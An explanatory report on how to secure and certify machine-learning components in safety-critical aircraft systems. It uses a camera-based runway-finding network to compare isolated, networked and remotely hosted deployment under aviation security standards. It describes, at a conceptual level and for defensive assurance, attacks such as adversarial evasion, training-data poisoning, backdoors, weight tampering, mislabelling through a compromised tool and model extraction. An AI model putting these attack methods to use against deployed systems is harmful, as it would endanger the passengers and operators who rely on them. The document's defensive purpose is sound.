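# Cybersecurity assurance for machine learning in safety-critical embedded systems: isolated, networked and remotely hosted models

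## Three places to run a model, and the ways it can be attacked

A safety-critical embedded system is a computer that is part of a larger machine and whose errors can injure or kill people. Examples include the computer that moves an airliner's control surfaces, the brake controller in a car, the dosing unit in an infusion pump and the trip system that shuts down a chemical reactor. These computers tend to do one job for many years, with tight limits on power, memory and response time. In aviation, an authority such as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) must accept the safety evidence for them before the aircraft may carry passengers.

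For most of the history of these systems, engineers wrote the software by hand, and the rules were developed for that kind of software. Under DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, developers write requirements and trace every line of code to one of them. Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning*, explain why this fails for a trained model. Nobody can describe every way a runway may look in different weather and light and through imperfect sensors. Developers instead collect millions of images, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's numerical parameters, called weights, until the outputs match the images' labels. No weight corresponds to a requirement, so a reviewer could read every weight and still not know whether the model will mistake a wet taxiway for a runway.

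Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) write in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* that data determine what a learned component does, as instructions do for conventional software. Both groups limit themselves to offline learning, in which developers finish the training and freeze the weights before the system enters service. A model that kept learning in flight would be much harder to assure because its function would keep changing. To fill the gap that traceability leaves, EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* proposes "learning assurance", which is evidence about the data, the training and the testing. The guidance is a concept paper that gives an early view of what the agency expects to ask for, and is not yet a rule.

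### Accident and intent

Safety engineering deals with accidents caused by things like worn parts, lightning, design mistakes and tired crews, while security deals with people who mean to cause harm. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the agency's advice on showing that a large aeroplane's systems are safe enough, makes this distinction in its definition of "external events", which includes gusts, icing and bird strikes but excludes sabotage and similar intentional acts.

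An accidental failure and an attack can look the same from the cockpit. Low sun or a deliberately painted stripe might produce the same wrong runway on the display. But safety analysis relies on probabilities and on failures being independent. Neither applies to an attacker, who can choose the worst moment, cause two failures together, and repeat the attack on every aircraft with the same software. Aviation therefore has a second family of standards, for airworthiness security, alongside its safety standards.

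Most work on assuring machine learning has come from the field of safety. Delseny and colleagues list cybersecurity among the topics they do not address. In the Aerospace Industries Association's *Considering Security of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Essential in Aviation* (2024), engineers from Boeing, GE Aerospace, Honeywell and Northrop Grumman warned that the standards then in preparation guarded against unintentional errors but not intentional ones.

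### One runway finder, three arrangements

EASA's guidance includes a suitable worked example, a visual landing system from the company Daedalean. A camera on the aircraft's nose supplies colour images, 512 pixels square. A neural network finds the runway in the image, then works out its geometry from a cropped picture. Conventional software computes where the aircraft is relative to the runway, smooths the result over successive frames, and shows the pilot how far the aircraft is to the side of the glide path, or above or below it. The system gives information but recommends no action, so it falls at the lowest level of EASA's scale, Level 1A. Daedalean designed it for light aircraft in daylight and clear weather. The running example here is the same function on a large aeroplane, where it still only advises the crew.

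Suppose first that the model runs on an *isolated platform*, a box with its own camera, computer and small display, and no data connection to any other network while it operates. A trust boundary is a point where data or commands pass between parts that different organisations protect, or that have different degrees of protection. The box has two obvious trust boundaries: the lens, where light enters from whatever is in view, and the maintenance port, where a technician can load whatever they choose. A third comes earlier, at the factory, where the finished model arrives from the people who trained it.

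However, isolation limits the inputs a model can use. The design in EASA's case takes GPS position, terrain elevation and phase of flight from other aircraft systems, so it is not isolated by this definition. To isolate it, a designer would have to give up those inputs or duplicate their sources inside the box.

On a *networked platform*, the same computer sits on the avionics network, receives those data and sends its output to the main cockpit displays. Every connection to the computer is now a trust boundary, and so are some indirect ones. If a gateway links the avionics network to an airline's maintenance server, the security of the runway finder depends partly on that gateway. The runway finder's designers may never have met the people who built the gateway.

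With *remote hosting*, the camera and display stay on the aircraft, but the model runs on servers on the ground. The aircraft sends images to the servers over a data link and receives runway positions. This version is hypothetical, but it shows where the boundaries are: the radio link, the ground networks, the programming interface (API) through which the service accepts requests, and, if the servers are rented, the boundary between the airline and a cloud company whose staff administer the machines.

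Real systems mix these arrangements. Daedalean's network runs on board, but EASA notes that it might be trained in the cloud, for access to many graphics processors. The safeguards in that case are to check the integrity of the data throughout and to verify the trained model without relying on the training process. EASA also wants applicants to record data in service, and those recordings could easily end up in the next training set. So a system can be isolated during a flight without being isolated throughout its life.

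### What an attacker needs

The usual catalogue of attacks on learned models comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST (2025) sorts them by what the attacker wants and by what he must control: the training data, the labels, the model's parameters, the source code, or the inputs at run time. The least demanding form of access is the ability to send queries and read the answers. Knowledge matters too. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, and a black-box attacker has little more than the interface that any user has. (The catalogue also covers attacks on privacy, which recover training data. They matter more for patients' scans than for photographs of runways.)

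**Evasion.** The attacker alters an input so that an otherwise sound model gives a wrong output. The altered input, called an adversarial example, often looks normal to people. To attack a camera-based model, the attacker needs control over part of the scene, such as paint or light near the runway threshold. This is possible in all three arrangements because they all use a camera. Remote hosting adds the chance to alter images on their way to the server. On a networked platform, an intruder could also falsify the GPS and terrain data that the surrounding software uses, though strictly that is an attack on the system and not on the vision model. Access does not guarantee success, and experiments are needed to show whether a painted pattern still works from a moving aircraft.

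**Poisoning** happens months earlier, during training. An attacker who controls part of the training data can change what the model learns. In a backdoor attack, the model behaves normally until the attacker's chosen pattern appears in the image. NIST notes that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the run-time input, so the attacker must later place the pattern by the runway. An attacker who controls the training code can also plant a backdoor, particularly when the developer outsources training.

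None of this depends on where the finished model runs. Even a device with no connections inherits whatever went wrong in training, though a remote service whose operator retrains it every month gives the attacker more chances. In EASA's case, Daedalean keeps its data on its own infrastructure and uses cryptographic checksums. That is sensible, but a checksum reveals only whether a file has changed since the checksum was computed, so it can't detect an image that was already bad when it arrived.

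**Tampering with stored weights.** The weights are stored in a file, and whoever can overwrite it controls the model. On an isolated platform, the attacker needs access to the maintenance port, or to the supply chain before the technician loads the file. On a networked platform that accepts updates over the network, anyone who breaks into the update path can replace the file. On a server, anyone with administrator rights can do so. Nobody would spot the change by reading the weights, but a digital signature would expose it immediately unless the attacker also had the signing key. Conventional security therefore probably handles this attack better than any other attack on the model.

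**Model extraction** harms nobody directly, but it turns a black-box attacker into a white-box one, who can prepare an evasion attack on his own copy of the model. EASA makes the same point about what it calls oracle attacks, in which an attacker feeds a model crafted inputs and studies the outputs, and it treats the loss of intellectual property as the smaller worry. Isolated and networked platforms store the weights on every aircraft, so an attacker may need only one discarded unit if its memory is unprotected. Remote hosting leaves no unit on the aircraft to take apart, but an attacker may be able to query the service, and NIST gives cloud-hosted models as its example of query access. An operator can reduce this risk, but not eliminate it, by restricting the service to its own aircraft.

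**Denial of service** means stopping the model's answer or delaying it until it is useless. An attacker can do little to an isolated system beyond dazzling its camera, but can flood the bus with traffic if the model is on a shared network. A remote service can be disrupted by jamming the radio link, overloading the servers or an outage at the provider. Energy-latency attacks, which are specific to machine learning, use crafted inputs to make the model consume more time and power than it should, and they require only query access.

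**Ordinary software exploits.** An attacker who can take over the computer has little need for the attacks above, because he can put whatever he likes on the display without touching the model. A flaw in the code that decodes images, loads updates or parses network messages might let him do this. Each interface is a possible way in, so a networked box is more exposed than an isolated one, and a server, with its operating system, web software and other customers, is more exposed still. NIST leaves attacks on the platform to conventional cybersecurity. The Aerospace Industries Association expects existing aviation processes to deal with most vulnerabilities in code that handles outside inputs, but it found that the guidance current in 2024 offered no protection against poisoned data.

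### How bad, and how rare

How much evidence a function needs depends on the worst effect its failure could have. The FAA sorts failure conditions on large aeroplanes by severity and limits how often each may occur. The last column gives the development assurance level (DAL) normally assigned to each class, from A, the most rigorous, down to E, for functions with no effect on safety.

| Severity | Effect | Average probability per flight hour, at most about | DAL |
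|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ (for reference; no calculation required) | D |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | A |

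The probabilities are averages over the whole life of every aircraft of the type. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 25 years would fly 75 million hours. Over that time, the limits would allow any one major failure condition about 750 times, a hazardous one seven or eight times, and a catastrophic one 0.075 times, so nobody expects to see it. Also, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

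These figures suit parts that wear out but apply poorly to design errors, because nobody can test a complex system in all its possible states. DALs therefore set how carefully people must specify, build and check a function, in proportion to the harm it could do. Security has a parallel grade, the security assurance level (SAL). Threat conditions are the harmful effects an attacker could cause, and SAL 3 applies to the more severe ones.

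EASA judges that the runway finder could contribute to failure conditions up to hazardous, and to worse ones if it steered an autopilot. The dangerous case is presumably a believable runway in the wrong place, since a blank display is a nuisance that the crew would notice immediately. If so, denial of service is the least serious threat while the system only advises, and the attacks that leave a confident wrong answer on the display (evasion, poisoning, altered weights, a hijacked computer) matter most.

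A hazardous failure condition normally calls for level B, but EASA will not initially accept level A or B items in the machine-learned part of a system. Even without considering attacks, a designer who wants approval therefore has to arrange the rest of the aircraft so that an error by the network cannot cause that much harm on its own.

EASA concedes that no commonly recognised protection for learned models has proved effective in all cases, and it expects the models' initial protection to weaken faster than that of standard aviation technology. NIST adds that widely used learning algorithms lack the kind of security proofs that cryptographers rely on, so developers adopt many defences because they appear to work. Engineers have far more practice with gateways, signatures, independent monitors and simple fallbacks, but the security argument cannot rest on these alone. A gateway does not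 protect against tampering with what the camera sees or against a malicious image already planted in the training set, and with a remote service, another company owns most of the architecture. Views differ on how much of the security claim can rest on the architecture and how much must rest on evidence about the model itself.

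## The view that existing aircraft security rules cover a fixed, isolated model

A model that nobody retrains in service is a fixed data file. The runway finder uses the same weights and the same calculations on every flight. Airliners have carried data files such as terrain databases and engine control tables for decades, and the industry has established rules for protecting them from intruders. People who take this view would apply those rules to the runway finder and add no others. If the computer that holds the file also has no data connection in flight, most of the attackers regulators worry about can't reach it.

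Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) defend one half of the argument from the safety side in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*. They checked whether a frozen neural network could meet each objective of DO-178C and its companion standards at Level D. In their workflow, training happens before the software process starts. Programmers receive the finished network as a set of low-level requirements, which are detailed enough to write code from, and can implement it directly because it consists of simple arithmetic. DO-178C has no objectives for low-level requirements at Level D, so developers don't have to trace each weight to a function, which nobody can do. They load the resulting software and track its versions as they would for any other software. Dmitriev et al. conclude that developers can meet every applicable objective with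 standard methods.

However, Level D is for functions whose failure has a minor effect, and the runway finder's failure could be hazardous. At higher levels, developers must trace the low-level requirements and measure how much of the code their tests exercise. Tracing is practically impossible for a network, and the measurement is uninformative because a single random input can exercise all of the code. Dmitriev and colleagues also considered the DO-178C category that sounds most like a file of fixed content, the parameter data file, which holds things like configuration tables. They ruled it out because a developer would have to verify all the behaviour that the file's contents produce, which nobody can do for a large network.

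This weakens the security argument less than it might seem to. On this view, security engineers need to know only that the file on the aircraft is the one that passed the tests and that nobody can replace it, so they can do without knowing what every weight does. The main disagreement is over whether they need to know more. Dmitriev and colleagues do not address security, so that part of the argument has to come from the aircraft security rules.

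### The legal duty

EASA introduced the European requirement, CS 25.1319, in *CS-25 Amendment 25* in July 2020. Manufacturers must protect a large aeroplane's equipment, systems and networks from "intentional unauthorised electronic interactions" that could harm the aeroplane's safety. They must show that they have identified and assessed the security risks and mitigated them "as necessary", and they must give operators procedures that keep the protection working. EASA's accompanying notes let the manufacturer choose the mitigation and exclude systems with no effect on safety, such as a device that processes passengers' credit cards. The requirement makes no exception for machine learning, so it applies to equipment containing a neural network in the same way as to other equipment.

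In the United States, nearly the same wording is still a proposal, the FAA's *Equipment, Systems, and Network Information Security Protection* (2024), which would also number the section 25.1319. Both texts come from an advisory working group that included both agencies. EASA adopted the group's wording directly, while the FAA rearranged it to fit its other regulations. The FAA left out small aeroplanes and helicopters, for which it considers its existing rules sufficient, whereas EASA wrote cybersecurity provisions for those too. Daedalean's original light-aircraft system would therefore come under a specific security rule in Europe but only general rules in the United States.

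The FAA published its proposal on 21 August 2024 and took comments for two months. By 1 June 2026 it had not sent a final rule to the White House budget office for approval, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *Aircraft Cybersecurity Special Conditions* (2026). Meanwhile, the agency still sets security conditions aircraft by aircraft. A manufacturer can generally meet the access requirement in those conditions by showing either isolation or protection, so a system that is isolated by design already meets it.

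European manufacturers can find the details of how to comply in EASA's *AMC 20-42 Airworthiness information security risk assessment* (2020). AMC stands for "acceptable means of compliance", and a manufacturer may use another means if EASA accepts it. AMC 20-42 recognises standards that two industry bodies, EUROCAE in Europe and RTCA in the United States, write jointly and publish under separate numbers. ED-202A (RTCA's DO-326A) sets out the activities, ED-203A (DO-356A) provides the methods, and a third pair covers aircraft already in service.

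### The security process on an isolated box

The manufacturer first defines the *security scope*, which sets out what it is protecting, where the system's boundaries are, and what it assumes about everyone outside them. In the runway finder, the protected items include the model's weights, the surrounding software and the keys that the box uses to check new files. The boundaries are the lens and the maintenance port.

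Isolation pays off immediately here. The FAA lists ten sources from which vulnerabilities can enter a modern airliner, including the internet, satellite links, airport networks and portable devices such as pilots' tablets. Only three apply to an isolated box: field-loadable software, maintenance laptops and USB devices. (GPS data would make a fourth if the designer has put a GPS receiver inside the box to replace the aircraft's own.)

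It is harder to determine whether the rules cover attacks through a camera lens. The FAA defines an intentional unauthorised electronic interaction as human action that involves unauthorised access to information or aircraft system interfaces, or their unauthorised use, disruption or modification. The definition includes malware but excludes physical attacks such as electromagnetic jamming. Paint beside a runway looks like a physical attack, and it alters nothing on the aircraft. However, a lens feeding a computer is arguably an interface, and a deliberately misleading picture is arguably an unauthorised use of it. Neither CS 25.1319 nor the FAA's definition settles the point. If the definition is read to exclude such attacks, a manufacturer could complete every remaining step without considering an evasion attack.

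Engineers next grade the *threat conditions*, using the same severity classes that they use for accidental failures. For the runway finder, the most important threat condition is a believable runway in the wrong place. Isolation doesn't change the grade, because a false runway is equally dangerous whether the attack arrives by USB stick or satellite link.

A *threat scenario* then connects an attacker to a threat condition. *Enabling Airworthiness Security by a Holistic Security Engineering Process at various Aircraft Design Levels* (Blecken, Hintze and God, 2024) divides it into an origin, the vulnerabilities, the attack path, any *security measures* along that path, and the resulting threat condition. A list for the isolated runway finder might look like this.

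| Way in | What the attacker does | Main measure against it |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance port | Loads altered weights from a laptop or USB device | The box accepts only files with a valid digital signature |
| Maintenance port | Exploits a flaw in the loading software | Careful development of the loader, and attempts to break it |
| Developer or supplier | Poisons the training data before the developer signs the file | The developer's own security and its checks on data |
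| Lens | Puts a misleading pattern near the runway | None in the box; the crew's own view and other instruments |

The view is most convincing for the first two rows. Loading files safely is an old problem, and it makes no difference that this file holds a neural network. According to the minutes of a joint RTCA and EUROCAE committee meeting (RTCA, 2025), a Delta Air Lines representative observed that digital signatures work the same way for executable software and for data. Developers can therefore sign a set of weights without first deciding whether it is software or data. The third and fourth rows are harder, because in both the file on the aircraft is exactly the one the developer signed.

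Engineers judge the *effectiveness* of the security measures by estimating how hard each attack would be. *Pen testing avionics under ED-203A*, by Pen Test Partners, describes a score from 0, for no protection, to 30, for very high protection. The score depends on the preparation, skill and tools an attack requires, and on how long the attacker's window of opportunity is. Engineers have to work through every possible route from one part of the system to the next.

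Isolation should rate well on this scale against an attack through the maintenance port, because the attacker, or someone they have fooled or bribed, has to be at the aircraft while it is on the ground, with a loading tool and a file that the onboard unit will accept. Isolation adds little against a pattern placed beside the runway. The runway is there all day, so the main difficulty is preparing the attack, which is easier with a copy of the model to practise on.

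The manufacturer also has to check that the measures work. EASA expects it to combine analysis, inspections, reviews and security-oriented robustness testing and, where necessary, to run tests from the perspective of a potential adversary.

### Security levels and development levels

How much checking a security measure needs depends on its SAL, which runs from 0 to 3, with 3 the most demanding. LDRA, which sells software-testing tools, describes the scale on its *Aerospace security framework* page as only nominally analogous to the DAL scale. Both start from severity, but a DAL is assigned to a function or an item, while a SAL is assigned to a security measure and reflects the severity of the threat condition the measure is meant to prevent.

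One piece of code can therefore have two different grades. Suppose the runway finder's signature checker breaks and rejects every file. Mechanics can't load an update, but this barely affects the flight. If an attacker can trick the same checker into accepting a malicious file, the crew may see a false runway. The checker might therefore need a high SAL even if its accidental failures look almost harmless. The neural network might have a demanding DAL but no SAL of its own, because it is an asset to protect rather than a security measure.

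That doesn't remove the network from the process entirely. Blecken and colleagues count 39 security assurance objectives in ED-203A, of which 32 apply to individual software and hardware items. Some have no counterpart in DO-178C. Two of these require the manufacturer to identify, evaluate and treat vulnerabilities in both the assets being protected and the security measures. A network's susceptibility to misleading patterns would seem to fall under these two objectives. Others concern *refutation*, in which testers use the attack scenarios to look for new vulnerabilities instead of checking the product against its requirements. Compliance with DO-178C doesn't count toward any of these objectives, because its software processes do not address security.

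The objectives on security requirements, design and verification, by contrast, resemble what DO-178C developers already do, and a manufacturer can reuse that work if it took deliberate interference into account. Reuse saves work on the signature checker, but its benefit is more doubtful for the network, because the reused work could include the code-coverage measurements that Dmitriev and colleagues found unrepresentative.

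In 2025 there was still disagreement over how many measures a threat condition requires and at what level. The Cologne minutes refer to a requirement that hazardous conditions have one measure at SAL 3 and another at SAL 1. This provides defence in depth, so that some protection remains if the first measure fails. Members also discussed a pair at SAL 2 and SAL 1 for major conditions. Stefan Schwindt of GE Aerospace warned that American and European practice could diverge if this pair was justified on the grounds that major conditions are unsafe. The FAA uses the term "unsafe condition" only for catastrophic and hazardous cases, while EASA also includes major ones that occur frequently.

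An EASA presentation proposed recognising SAL 1 for non-technical measures. Schwindt objected that SALs address only technical solutions, and another member suggested accepting physical and operational controls where there is evidence that they work.

Whether locked panels, staff passes and hangar procedures count as a security barrier probably matters more for an isolated box than for a connected one. An isolated box has no network gateway to act as a second barrier, so these measures make up much of the remaining protection. If they don't count, the designer has to build another technical measure into the box itself.

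### Residual risk, and what happens when something changes

The manufacturer adds measures and reassesses until every residual risk is acceptable. EASA sets no universal threshold for what is acceptable. For example, a threat condition with a major effect might be acceptable on a large helicopter but, depending on the level of threat, unacceptable on a large aeroplane.

AMC 20-42 requires either that the systems have no identifiable vulnerabilities or that nobody can exploit the vulnerabilities to produce an unacceptable effect. A network that reads camera images will hardly ever meet the first condition because, according to EASA's own machine-learning guidance, no recognised protection works in all cases. The manufacturer of the runway finder would have to accept that the weaknesses exist and argue that nobody can reach the file and that the crew would notice a false runway in time to respond.

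That argument can go out of date because attackers can find new methods even when the model's weights are frozen. Someone who found a better way to design misleading patterns could use it against every aircraft that carries the same file. EASA expects manufacturers to assess threats that they did not foresee and, if one of them creates an unacceptable threat condition, to notify operators and the authority.

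If the manufacturer responds by retraining the network, the isolated box needs a new file, and the manufacturer has to work out how far the change affects the existing security evidence. The newer edition of the process standard, EUROCAE's *ED-202B Airworthiness Security Process Specification* (2024), improves the discussion of this kind of analysis and adds a questionnaire for it. New weights would presumably require this analysis even if the code and connectors stayed the same.

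Recognition of the new edition has been slower. An EASA notice of 30 July 2026 still lists ED-202A, not ED-202B, among the standards that AMC 20-42 recognises. The notice, *ER-042 "Discussions related to Aeronautical Information System Security (AISS) Standards" published* (Papageorgiou, 2026), announces a EUROCAE report that answers common industry questions about applying ED-202B and ED-203A and discusses the more complex topics at length. RTCA has published the same text as RR-003.

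ER-042 appears to be the question-and-answer document the committee was working on in Cologne. If so, it changes little for the runway finder. The committee's leaders wanted a report because it would clarify the standards without adding requirements or changing the means of compliance. Some members thought several of the hardest subjects, including the table that allocates SALs, were too controversial and wanted to leave them for a later revision of ED-203A. Manufacturers should get more consistent answers about the present process from ER-042, but it is unlikely to contain a new requirement for learned models.

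### How near the machine-learning standard comes

A joint committee of EUROCAE and the engineering society SAE International has been working since 2019 on how to develop and approve aviation systems that contain machine learning. Its main standard has two numbers, ARP6983 and ED-324. The committee presented a draft to the FAA in August 2025, in the slides *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025).

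The drafters come very close to this view when they write that "Once deployed, an ML model is software", and that it is then either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. The first issue's restrictions also suit a fixed file, since it covers only supervised learning, in which developers train the model on labelled examples, and only models that do not adapt in service.

The first issue also stops at DAL C, so the developer may not use the standard if the hazard analysis produces a higher level for the learned item. EASA's machine-learning guidance sets the same limit for now, so the runway finder would again depend on the rest of the aircraft to bring the network's own level down. DAL C still goes well beyond the Level D case that Dmitriev and colleagues made, though reaching it took a new standard. The drafters' premise is that the traceability problem leaves a gap in the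 current approach. For them, "a model is software" describes the finished product and doesn't imply that the old software standards were enough to produce it.

The committee's slides also put information security out of scope, without giving a reason. Committees leave topics out because another document covers them, but also because the topics are difficult and the deadline is close. The exclusion therefore doesn't establish that the committee thinks existing security standards cover the subject, and it has since started a separate report on information security.

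The standard is late. The first ballot within SAE drew about 1,800 comments, and in August 2025 the committee was aiming to publish in June 2026. In October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026.

### What has to be trusted

The points so far support the view as long as the manufacturer can trust how the model file gets onto the aircraft, how the developer trained the model, and what the camera captures.

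**Trusted loading** is the best founded of these, though it requires more than isolation from a network. The Cologne meeting discussed what counts as adequate protection for a file. A cyclic redundancy check, the traditional checksum, catches accidental corruption, but an attacker can make a different file with the same value. The stronger SHA-256 function makes that infeasible with known methods. Neither shows who sent the file, so the box also needs a signature or something equivalent. One member warned against a false sense of security in closed systems, where people assume that integrity alone is sufficient. Members disagreed about how much to prescribe. Some thought ARINC 645-1, an airline-industry standard for handling software securely, was too stringent in certain cases, and preferred to state how strong the cryptography must be and leave the method open.

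Security also depends on the equipment used for loading. Some companies do their own maintenance and secure their data loaders as part of their ordinary IT. The onboard unit may have no connections in flight, but every few months it connects to a loader that could have been on an office network since the last load.

**Trusted training** has much less support in the aircraft rules. CS 25.1319 applies to the aeroplane's equipment, systems and networks, which do not include the computers that trained the runway finder. AMC 20-42 tells the manufacturer to determine the security environment, including its assumptions about outside organisations and their processes, so the training company would enter the analysis as an assumption. A signature would not reveal a backdoor planted before the developer signed the file, and neither would the tests, unless they happened to include the attacker's pattern.

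Other rules might fill part of this gap. Europe has begun to require many aviation organisations to manage the security of their own information systems under rules known as Part-IS, and the Cologne minutes describe a duty to identify interfaces with other organisations. That could cover a training company, or at least the manufacturer's dealings with one. But one member noted that Part-IS does not apply to every operator, and an FAA official expected no equivalent requirement in the United States for some time. Good security at the training company would also protect only against intruders, not against poisoned images that a developer downloads from a public source.

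The assumption of **trusted sensors** has the least support. The device can check a file's signature because the developer put one there, but a runway has no signature to check. If someone paints a pattern beside the threshold, a working camera will send the network an authentic image of it. Draft ED-324 proposes treating sensors, along with graphics processors and memory, as random hardware, meaning parts that fail by chance. That is reasonable for a cracked lens or a dead pixel, but a camera's failure rate doesn't measure how often someone will deliberately alter the scene in front of it.

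## The view that a learned model needs security evidence of its own

Signatures and locked maintenance ports protect the finished model file, but people who take the second view also want to know what protected the images, labels and training computers before the developer signed it. They would have the developer produce security evidence about the data, the training and the model's response to hostile inputs, in addition to what the aircraft rules already require of any computer.

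### What the manufacturers asked for

The cybersecurity subcommittee of the Aerospace Industries Association, which represents companies that would have to pay for the extra evidence, published an early statement of this view in February 2024. Stefan Schwindt of GE Aerospace, who later took part in the Cologne argument over security levels, chaired the subcommittee.

The subcommittee agrees with much of the first view. It thinks the existing standards for airborne software, software tools and airworthiness security may well help to secure the application on the aircraft, but that they don't extend beyond it. Even a nearly flawless implementation of a network can be dangerous, because the network's behaviour also depends on the data set and the development environment, and an attacker can tamper with either.

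Suppose an intruder alters the runway finder's labelling tool so that it marks every runway slightly to the left of its true position. The network will learn the offset. If the developer labelled the test images with the same tool, the network's output will match their labels and it will pass. Programmers will then implement the network correctly, and the box will accept the file because its signature is valid. Nobody working under the aircraft software rules will have made a mistake. This is close to what the subcommittee calls bias introduction, which it lists beside data poisoning as a threat that the guidance of the time did not address.

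The aviation standard for qualifying software tools, DO-330, doesn't obviously help. According to the subcommittee, qualification gives assurance that a tool performs a process as well as a person would. That assurance is more useful against bugs in the tool than against someone who changes its output on purpose.

The paper names two other threats outside the guidance. *Model bypassing* means creating conditions in which the system never calls the model. The networked runway finder takes the phase of flight from other aircraft systems, so an intruder who falsified that signal might keep the model from starting. A *model logic threat* means extracting a deployed model and studying it to influence later rounds of training. Software for air traffic management has a safety standard, DO-278A, but in 2024 it had no matching security standard, so even less security guidance would have applied to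 a model on a ground server than to one in the aircraft.

The subcommittee wanted the joint SAE and EUROCAE committee to close these gaps in the first issue of its machine-learning standard. The guidance was to cover models trained or deployed on aircraft and on the ground, as well as the training environment. The subcommittee warned that without this guidance, applicants might be unable to show compliance, and authorities could not then grant approval.

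That warning probably goes too far. EASA expects to handle the first applications project by project, using special conditions and similar documents that draw on its own guidance. A determined applicant could therefore get a security case accepted before a standard is finished. The process would be slow, though, and two applicants might face different requirements for the same kind of network, so manufacturers have good reason to want a standard.

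They did not get what they asked for. The committee's security subgroup won approval in July 2025, about 17 months after the request, and the draft standard sent to the FAA a month later left information security out of scope. The subgroup's work is going into a separate report, which was still a draft in October 2026. If that report resembles ER-042, it will explain how to apply existing requirements without adding new ones, and a manufacturer using the first issue of ED-324 will have to find the security evidence elsewhere.

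The subcommittee had also hoped for material from the US government. It pointed to Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which directed federal agencies to research AI security and develop standards. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The subcommittee noted that the FAA's draft roadmap for AI did not specifically address cybersecurity.

### EASA's three objectives

Issue 2 of EASA's machine-learning guidance, published in March 2024, gives European applicants more specific direction. It adds three objectives to the ordinary airworthiness security process for systems that contain a learned model. The right-hand column below applies them to the runway finder as an example.

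| Objective | What the applicant should do | What this could involve for the runway finder |
|---|---|---|
| IS-01 | Identify the security risks that affect safety, for the system *and its data sets*, including threats that machine learning introduces | List who can change an image or a label, what a pattern near the threshold could do, and what someone could learn by feeding pictures to a spare unit |
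| IS-02 | Document how it will reduce those risks | Require two people to approve a change to the labels, and train on altered images as well as clean ones |
| IS-03 | Validate and verify that the measures reduce the risks to an acceptable level | Have a tester try to slip false labels past the reviewers, and run the finished network on images designed to fool it |

The words "and its data sets" in IS-01 are the largest departure from the first view. Under IS-01 the applicant has to examine a training company's image store directly, whereas the ordinary process treats it as an assumption. EASA names evasion, poisoning and oracle attacks as the attacks to consider. It refers applicants to *Securing Machine Learning Algorithms*, a 2021 report from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, for the wider list of threats.

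For IS-02, the applicant is expected to add controls specific to machine learning to the ordinary ones. EASA notes that some of these controls seem to correspond to learning assurance objectives the applicant must already meet, which is relevant to concerns about duplication.

IS-03 has the least support. EASA's example for poisoning is a technique called STRIP, in which a tester overlays a suspect image with several unrelated ones and watches how the network's answers change. With an ordinary image, the answers vary a lot. If the image contains a backdoor's trigger, they tend to stay the same. STRIP's inventors meant it to screen images during operation, whereas EASA suggests using it before the model enters service. At that stage, the testers would already need an image containing the trigger. They might find one among the training images, but an attacker has no reason to leave one in the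 test set. STRIP also relies on the spread of a classifier's answers, so somebody would have to adapt it for the runway finder, which gives positions.

#### How the objectives scale

EASA scales all its objectives by how much authority the system has relative to the human and by the assurance level of the item that contains the model. In fields that use SALs, including aircraft certification, it also scales the three security objectives by SAL. Depending on the objective and the SAL, the applicant must satisfy the objective *with independence*, which generally means that someone other than the person who did the work verifies it, satisfy it without needing that independent verification, or negotiate with the authority over whether and how to satisfy it.

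This arrangement is awkward because the applicant chooses security measures, and so learns their SALs, only after identifying the risks. IS-01 is the step that identifies the risks, so there may be no SAL to look up at that point. Presumably the applicant would work from the severity of the threat condition and use the SAL that a measure against it would need. For a believable runway in the wrong place, that would put the work at the demanding end of the range.

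The guidance also limits how far other safeguards can replace this evidence. An applicant who can't fully meet the objectives on learning assurance or explainability may add a layer of protection that EASA calls safety risk mitigation. EASA says this layer is not meant to make up for gaps in the safety assessment or in information security. An applicant who adds a second landing aid might therefore need less evidence that the network generalises to new airports, but would still have to study how someone could attack the network. The applicant could still count the second aid as a way to reduce the harm from an attack.

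EASA would extend existing security rules to machine learning rather than create a separate regime. It considers CS 25.1319 still valid for systems with learned models, provided that extra standards and means of compliance are developed, and it wants applicants to use AMC 20-42 adapted to the technology. EASA therefore agrees with the first view about which rule should apply, but is much closer to the second about the evidence needed to satisfy it. It also wants systems designed to fail safely and securely when attackers use unforeseen methods.

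EASA (2026) has since released a proposed Issue 03, which was open for comment until 12 August 2026. It extends the framework to reinforcement learning, to symbolic AI and to more automated systems whose human user may be remote or absent.

### Who answers for the training data

Aircraft certification rules apply to a product, whereas Europe's Part-IS rules apply to organisations and can therefore cover the offices and servers where a developer keeps its images. Jones Day's *Civil Aviation Cybersecurity* explains their central requirement, an information security management system aligned with aviation safety. This is a standing arrangement for finding security risks, assigning responsibility for them, and checking that the controls still work. It covers the organisation's daily work, so it continues after the authority approves the aircraft.

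Part-IS consists of two regulations. The Aerospace Industries Association describes Regulation 2022/1645 as covering design and production organisations and airports, and Regulation 2023/203 as covering maintenance organisations, aircraft operators and organisations that train personnel. According to EASA, the first applies from 16 October 2025 and the second from 22 February 2026.

What this adds for the runway finder depends on who holds the data. If the company that designs the landing system is an approved design organisation and keeps its images in house, those images fall within the system it has to run, at least where tampering with them could affect safety. The company must then look for the risk of an intruder in the labelling software, whether or not anyone certifying the equipment asks about it.

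The images may also come from airlines. EASA wants in-service data recorded so that applicants can check that their assumptions still hold, and it asks for proper means to keep the data intact. An airline that stores camera frames for this purpose has had its own Part-IS duties since February 2026. If the airline sends those frames to the developer for the next training set, both organisations would be regulated, though someone still has to protect the transfer.

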